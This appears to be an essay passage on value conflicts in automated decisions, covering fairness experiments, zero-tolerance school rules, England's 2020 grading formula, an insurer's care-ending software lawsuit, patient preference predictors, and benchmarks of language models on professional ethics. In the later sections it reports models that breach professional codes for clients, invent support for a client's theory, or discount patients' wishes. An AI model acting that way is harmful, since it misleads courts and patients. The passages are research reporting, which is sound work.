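If value conflicts make automation disrespectful, people should object more when a machine settles one than when it settles a question of fact. The first experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia roughly tests this. Whether John's camera has a smudge is a question of fact, while his sentence depends on weighing the crime against his character and the stress he was under. The fairness gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Pasquale would expect that order, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.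 The sentence also involved up to ten extra years in prison, so higher stakes could explain a larger gap as easily as a value conflict could.

*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) compared how people perceive human and AI decisions about diagnosis and the allocation of medical resources. Formosa concluded that patients perceive AI as dehumanizing even when the outcome is identical, according to The Medical Republic's *Dignity over data*. However, Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?* reports that people preferred a human for diagnosis but showed signs of being less concerned about AI in allocation.

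That is awkward for Pasquale, because deciding who gets a scarce treatment is a value conflict, whereas a diagnosis is mostly a question of fact. Tasioulas thought a patient had little reason to care whether a human or a program read a scan. Perhaps people want impartiality when patients are competing for treatment. They may also see a diagnosis as more personal, since Formosa found that people worry a machine will miss what is unique about them. Either way, patients' sense of what is undignified does not follow the philosophers' distinction between facts and values.

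*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human reasoning, reports a survey covering 16 kinds of decision. Participants compared an AI that reasons like a human with one that reasons like a machine and one that hides its process, and were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning for only five kinds of decision. These included advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting, all of which prominently involve values. Participants could not choose a human, so the survey does not show that people want one for those decisions. It raises the possibility that some of what they want from a human is a way of reasoning, which a machine might one day provide.

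### Familiarity, students and clients

People's reactions may also change as they get used to machines. For the parole study, Bigman and Gray illustrated the machine with a picture of a supercomputer, which is very different from the chatbots that people now consult about health and legal problems. They suggested that people in countries where robots are more familiar, such as Japan, might be more accepting. If objections do fade, ratings of fairness would rise whether people had learned that they had nothing to fear or had forgotten what it was like to have someone consider their case.

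Little of this research involves students. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) used hypothetical government decisions, including school admissions, predictive policing and refugee placement, and varied how humans and machines shared the work. Its admissions case differs from Ms. Brown's because she knows Kate, while an admissions office mostly chooses among strangers.

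The experiments also leave out legal clients. John Smith faces a judge or an arbitrator, who is supposed to be neutral, rather than a lawyer who owes him loyalty. A defendant might accept a machine as a judge because it has no stake in his case, but reject it as an advocate for the same reason. None of them asked how a client would feel if a program, rather than his lawyer, decided to tell the court that he had lied.

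## What happened where rules or software took the decision

Most of the experiments asked people to imagine a machine's decision. Schools, an exam regulator and health insurers have used fixed rules or software to decide real cases, some of which involved conflicting duties.

### Zero tolerance in American schools

In 1994 the US Congress passed the Gun-Free Schools Act, which required states that took federal education money to have a law making schools expel students for at least a year if they brought a gun to school. Many districts went further and fixed punishments for knives, drugs, fighting and threats. Supporters of these "zero tolerance" policies expected them to treat students alike, deter misbehaviour and leave calmer classrooms for everyone else.

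In one well-known case, a ten-year-old in Colorado found that her mother had packed a small knife in her lunchbox for cutting an apple. She handed it to a teacher, and the school expelled her for having a weapon, under a rule that applied regardless of the circumstances.

The American Psychological Association's Zero Tolerance Task Force (2008), in *Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?*, found little support for any of the expected benefits of zero tolerance policies. Suspension and expulsion rates still varied widely between schools, and the staff and the school seemed to matter as much as the students' behaviour. Schools that removed more students had worse ratings for climate and lower achievement, even after researchers allowed for students' backgrounds. Suspended students tended to misbehave more later.

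Most of this evidence was correlational, and a school with worse problems may well suspend more students. The task force acknowledged that few studies had tested zero tolerance directly. In *Estimating the Effect of State Zero Tolerance Laws* (2016), F. Chris Curran came closer by comparing changes in states that adopted such laws with changes elsewhere. The laws were associated with a rise of half a percentage point in the share of students suspended, or about 50 more students in a district of 10,000. The rise was larger for Black students than for white students, and principals did not consistently report fewer behaviour problems.

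A fixed rule failed to make punishment more consistent because a rule against fighting applies only after somebody has decided that a shove was a fight and reported it. Zero tolerance took discretion away from the principal who set the punishment but left it with the adult who first saw the incident, whose choice is harder to review.

The task force recommended more flexibility, with removal reserved for the most serious behaviour. That would have spared the girl with the knife, but it would not by itself have made discipline fair, because racial gaps also appear when teachers use their own judgment.

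### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed A-level grades, which decide most university places. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

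Ofqual then worked out the grades for each subject at each school:

1. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years.
2. It used students' earlier exam results, mostly from age 16, to estimate how well those past students should have done and how well this year's students should do.
3. It adjusted the school's past results by the difference between the two estimates.
4. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
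5. It adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

The third step can be written as

P = C + r(q − p)

where *P* is the share of students who will get a certain grade, *C* is the share who got it in the past, *q* and *p* are the shares that earlier exam results predict for this year's and past students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose a school has 20 history students and Ofqual has earlier results for all of them, so *r* is 1. In the past, 10% of its history students got an A or better, although their earlier results predicted 15%. This year's students are stronger, and their results predict 20%. The formula gives 10 + 20 − 15, or 15%, so the top three students in the ranking get an A. The fourth gets a lower grade, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. If nobody had got an A in three years and this year's students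 looked no stronger than earlier ones, nobody could get an A.

Ofqual did not use teachers' own grades for subjects with more than about 15 students at a school. For groups of about five or fewer, it used those grades unchanged because there were too few past results to be reliable. For groups in between, it used a mixture. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at state comprehensives.

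When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Most of these were lower by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more. Students lost university places and protested, and many objected that Ofqual had judged them by the results of earlier students at their school. On 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the formula and gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

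| A-level results in England | Share of grades at A or A* |
|---|---|
| 2019, exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, formula | 27.6% |
| 2020, after the reversal | 38.1% |
| 2021, teachers' grades | 44.3% |
| 2023, exams | 26.5% |

The formula's grades were slightly higher overall than the 2019 exam grades, so students were objecting to their individual results rather than the overall level. Teachers' grades could be reasonable individually but were too high overall. A teacher with five students who could each get an A on a good day might reasonably propose five As, although one or two would probably have had a bad day in the exam. Thousands of such decisions inflated the national results, which made an A less informative to universities and put students from other years at a disadvantage when they competed with the class of 2020.

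Fairness to each student therefore conflicted with fairness between year groups. The education secretary had prioritised fairness between year groups when he told Ofqual to hold the national results steady, and the formula applied that choice. The reversal gave priority to fairness to each student. Better data could have reduced the number of wrong grades, but no formula could have settled how much grade inflation ministers should accept to avoid them.

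The aftermath also raised the question of who was answerable for the grades. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the public blamed ministers and Ofqual, whose chief regulator resigned. Still, nobody could explain to a student whose teacher had ranked her fairly why she in particular deserved a C.

### Insurers and the end of care

American courts are considering whether insurers let software decide when to stop paying for care. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Gene Lokken's family and others sued UnitedHealth, which sells private Medicare plans and owns the company that makes the program.

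According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, against his doctors' advice, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and pressed its staff to follow the program's estimates. UnitedHealth denies this, saying that the program is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

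The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten patients who appealed won, but it adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that share applied to 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Those wins would be strong evidence of 180 mistakes but would show little about the other 99,800 refusals, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. So few appeals would also suggest that a right of appeal does little for very ill people, who may not have the strength to use it.

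In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's own plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the surviving claims depend largely on who actually made the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether those claims are true. A similar lawsuit in Kentucky accuses Humana, another insurer, of misusing the same program.

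A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that software may have caused the rise, but it does not prove this or show that the extra refusals were wrong.

Even an accurate forecast would be a poor limit on care. If half of patients like Lokken recover within 17 days, an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would fail the half who need longer. How many days a patient will probably need is a question of fact, but how much an insurer should spend on a slow recovery at 91 is a question of values, and a program that predicts the first can easily end up determining the second. Laws like California's, which reserve refusals for qualified humans, would help only if those humans do more than check that the predicted number of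 days has passed.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Prediction may be more welcome when it concerns the patient's own wishes. When someone like David James can no longer speak for himself, a doctor or judge usually has to rely on relatives to say what he would have wanted. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their age, background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations. When a patient lost capacity, the predictor would estimate their wishes from the answers of similar people.

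Relatives set a low standard for software to beat in predicting what a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues for the finding that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further, describing them as no more reliable than chance. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, so 68% is better than chance, though not by much for a decision about someone's life.

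*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. It used answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

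The comparison with partners is the most useful result, because it concerns the same people and the same question. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If 65 in 100 people want resuscitation, a doctor who assumes everybody does will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The best model would still have been wrong about 29 in 100 people. It also predicted answers to a survey question, which may differ from what people want when they are dying.

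Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Such changes limit how accurate any prediction based on old information could become, whether a relative or a machine makes it.

The deeper objection is that a prediction based on other people bypasses the patient's own choice. Suppose a predictor predicts that a widower over 80 would refuse resuscitation because most such men do. He might refuse it, but being a widower would not be his reason. To answer this objection, Earp and colleagues propose in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that a language model be trained on the patient's own writing and digital records, so that the prediction reflects that person's values rather than a group average.

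*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against this personalized version and proposes a different use of AI. One difficulty is that nobody needs a prediction if a patient has written clearly about feeding tubes, because a relative can read what she wrote. If she has only posted about football and her grandchildren, a model's prediction about feeding tubes would be a guess. A personalized predictor is most likely to be useful between these cases, when the evidence is extensive but scattered and a program could find a pattern that a tired relative might miss.

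*Patient preference predictors revisited* raises the practical problem that these models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. A patient with a severe brain injury may face one decision in the first hours, when doctors cannot tell how far she will recover, and a different one a month later. An answer to "Would you want to be resuscitated?" may not help with either decision.

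Earp's side of the argument is stronger when the predictor is compared with current practice. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposal's defenders point out that relatives must often guess, under great stress, in cases where no option is medically best. Their guess is also a prediction, and if the patient never made a choice, the predictor doesn't bypass one. A predictor would do more harm if doctors used it to avoid asking patients who can still answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* therefore favours digital tools that help people make their own decisions in advance.

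*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

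The fear of bias has some basis. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained mostly on white patients' records could wrongly predict that other patients would refuse resuscitation. A model that used race as a predictor might be more accurate, but it would infer a Black patient's wishes partly from what other Black patients had chosen.

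### Language models and professional rules

People now ask general-purpose language models for legal and medical advice, so the conflicts that professionals face already arise in these systems, whether or not anyone planned for them. Asscher and Musolesi (2026) argue in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that AI developers have concentrated on general principles such as fairness and paid little attention to the ethics of particular professions. General and professional ethics can conflict, as when a lawyer's duty of confidentiality would leave someone else in danger.

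Asscher and Musolesi propose testing a model on a series of nearly identical cases. A client might tell an AI legal adviser about a vague threat to another person, then a more definite one, then an imminent one, and the tester would note when the model stops keeping the secret. This would show how much weight the model gives to confidentiality, but not whether that weight is right. They accept that whoever sets the standard for comparison makes a subjective choice.

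Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They took the correct answers from professional codes and regulations. On average, 95.9% of the recommended actions were appropriate, rising to 99.1% in legal cases about honesty. The models cited the relevant professional rule much less often, in 25.6% to 76.9% of answers depending on the model, and many of the other answers appealed to a general principle.

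A second experiment varied the stakes but kept the professional rule the same. A doctor, for example, should tell a patient about an error whether its effects are serious or slight. In cases about medical honesty, the model Llama 3.1 70B answered appropriately every time when the stakes were high, but only 8.8% of the time when they were low. In cases about medical confidentiality, another model, Gemma 3 27B, properly kept information confidential in 92.5% of low-stakes answers but only 30% of high-stakes ones, although the danger was never great enough to justify disclosure. In both kinds of case, the models seemed more likely to disclose information when the stakes were higher.

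Three of the 12 models graded all the answers, including their own, and no professional independently checked the scenarios. ContextAdapt tests one value at a time, so a high score does not show that a model can handle a conflict between two values.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) asked models to do the work instead of recommending what to do, and the results were much worse. The researchers took clauses from 15 Russian professional codes and wrote realistic requests for text that would breach them, such as a client statement that combines charges the code requires a professional to list separately. They tested 14 models and settings on 279 of these requests, and 67.1% of the answers breached the code. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided a breach 84.9% of the time, and the worst 11.8%. All of them nearly always helped with a matching legitimate request, so the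 better ones were not avoiding breaches by refusing everything.

When a model warned the user but did not refuse, it still produced the forbidden text 72.6% of the time. Models did best at protecting confidential information, where 61.1% of answers avoided a breach, compared with 27.9% for other duties. They did poorly on conflicts of interest and required procedures. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that general safety training covers privacy, whereas leaving something out of a document looks like ordinary editing.

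TenetBench and ContextAdapt used different rules and mostly different models, so the gap between their results is not a precise measure. But it fits a familiar human failing, where people who know a rule break it when a client asks for a routine document.

A client who intends to lie is likely to give a chatbot a false story and ask for help presenting it. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn legal consultations, found that they can adopt the client's view of the case without testing it, or invent support for a theory that favours him. A lawyer who did this would be neglecting the client as well as the court, because an opponent will test the story even if the lawyer does not. However, the benchmark measures poor independent judgment and does not show what a model would do after a client admitted in confidence that he planned to commit perjury.

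Research on discipline is even further from the teacher's problem. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested models for racial bias by asking which of two girls should be suspended and which should get detention. This works well for finding unequal treatment, but it leaves out the other students in the class.

### Whether models favour one value

Medicine provides the best tests of real conflicts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 cases in which two courses of action were both medically reasonable but served different values. In one, the choice was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them leave. Twenty-five American physicians each made one choice per case, and 12 language models each made ten.

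From these choices, Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, and eight of the 12 fell within the physicians' range. The other four gave the patient's wishes between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on how the options were labelled with the values they were thought to serve. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked value changed for six of the models, but the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

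*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much more agreement. The 11 models it tested chose between two defensible actions in 208 cases about rare diseases. Every model favoured justice above the other values, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. When the models chose justice, they were usually choosing to share resources equally, and less often to give priority to the sickest. So a model might refuse a child a $2 million treatment because it would use up too much of a shared budget, even if nothing else could help the child.

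GPT models were also more likely to favour the patient's wishes when an individual was making the decision than when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not change the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. Committees mostly appeared in cases about scarce resources, so the models may have been responding to the scarcity rather than to the committee. The study also used cases written by an AI system, and no physicians answered them for comparison.

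An earlier test, *PrinciplismQA* (2025), found that most models did best on questions about patients' wishes and fairness, and worst on those about doing the patient good. Across the three studies, the value that ranked highest depended on the model, the kind of case and the method of measurement. A hospital would therefore have to test its chosen model on cases like its own.

### The same answer for everyone

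Individual models answered far more consistently than the physicians did as a group. In the median case in Chandak and colleagues' study, about 18 of the 25 physicians chose one course and 7 the other. In at least half the cases, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times. If 1,000 patients faced that median dilemma, physicians like these would recommend one course to about 720 and the other to 280, while a typical model would probably recommend the same course to nearly all of them.

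Some of that consistency is better for patients. The cases stated what the patient or family wanted, so the disagreement came from the physicians themselves, and patients gain nothing when the advice depends on who is on duty. A hospital can also test a model on thousands of cases before using it, which it can't do with a new doctor.

The drawback is that a questionable weighting affects every patient. A patient whose doctor shows little interest in her wishes can ask for another, and colleagues may object. If a whole health service used one of the four models that gave little weight to patients' wishes, a second opinion from the same model would only repeat the first. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models with different priorities, but somebody would have to decide which models to include and how to combine their answers.

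Consistency can also hide how hard a choice is. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided physicians most, so a doctor could not tell from a consistent answer that colleagues would disagree. This is a problem for Chang's proposal that machines should recognize hard choices and return them to people. The models' written explanations were more helpful because they usually included values on both sides before the recommendation. A system could use those explanations to flag a conflict, provided that a confident recommendation did not make the flag easy to miss.

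In a further check with three models, Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences about patients' values without changing their meaning, and fewer than 9% of the recommendations changed. When they reversed the meaning, 23% changed. Two patients who expressed opposite values would therefore usually have received the same recommendation, though other facts in a case may have justified it.

A model's settings also affect how often it breaches the codes. In TenetBench, two models did so more often with a reasoning mode switched on. One of them avoided a breach in 63.8% of its answers with the mode off and 42.0% with it on. If a supplier changed such a setting, every professional who relied on the model would get different help, even though no profession had changed its rules.
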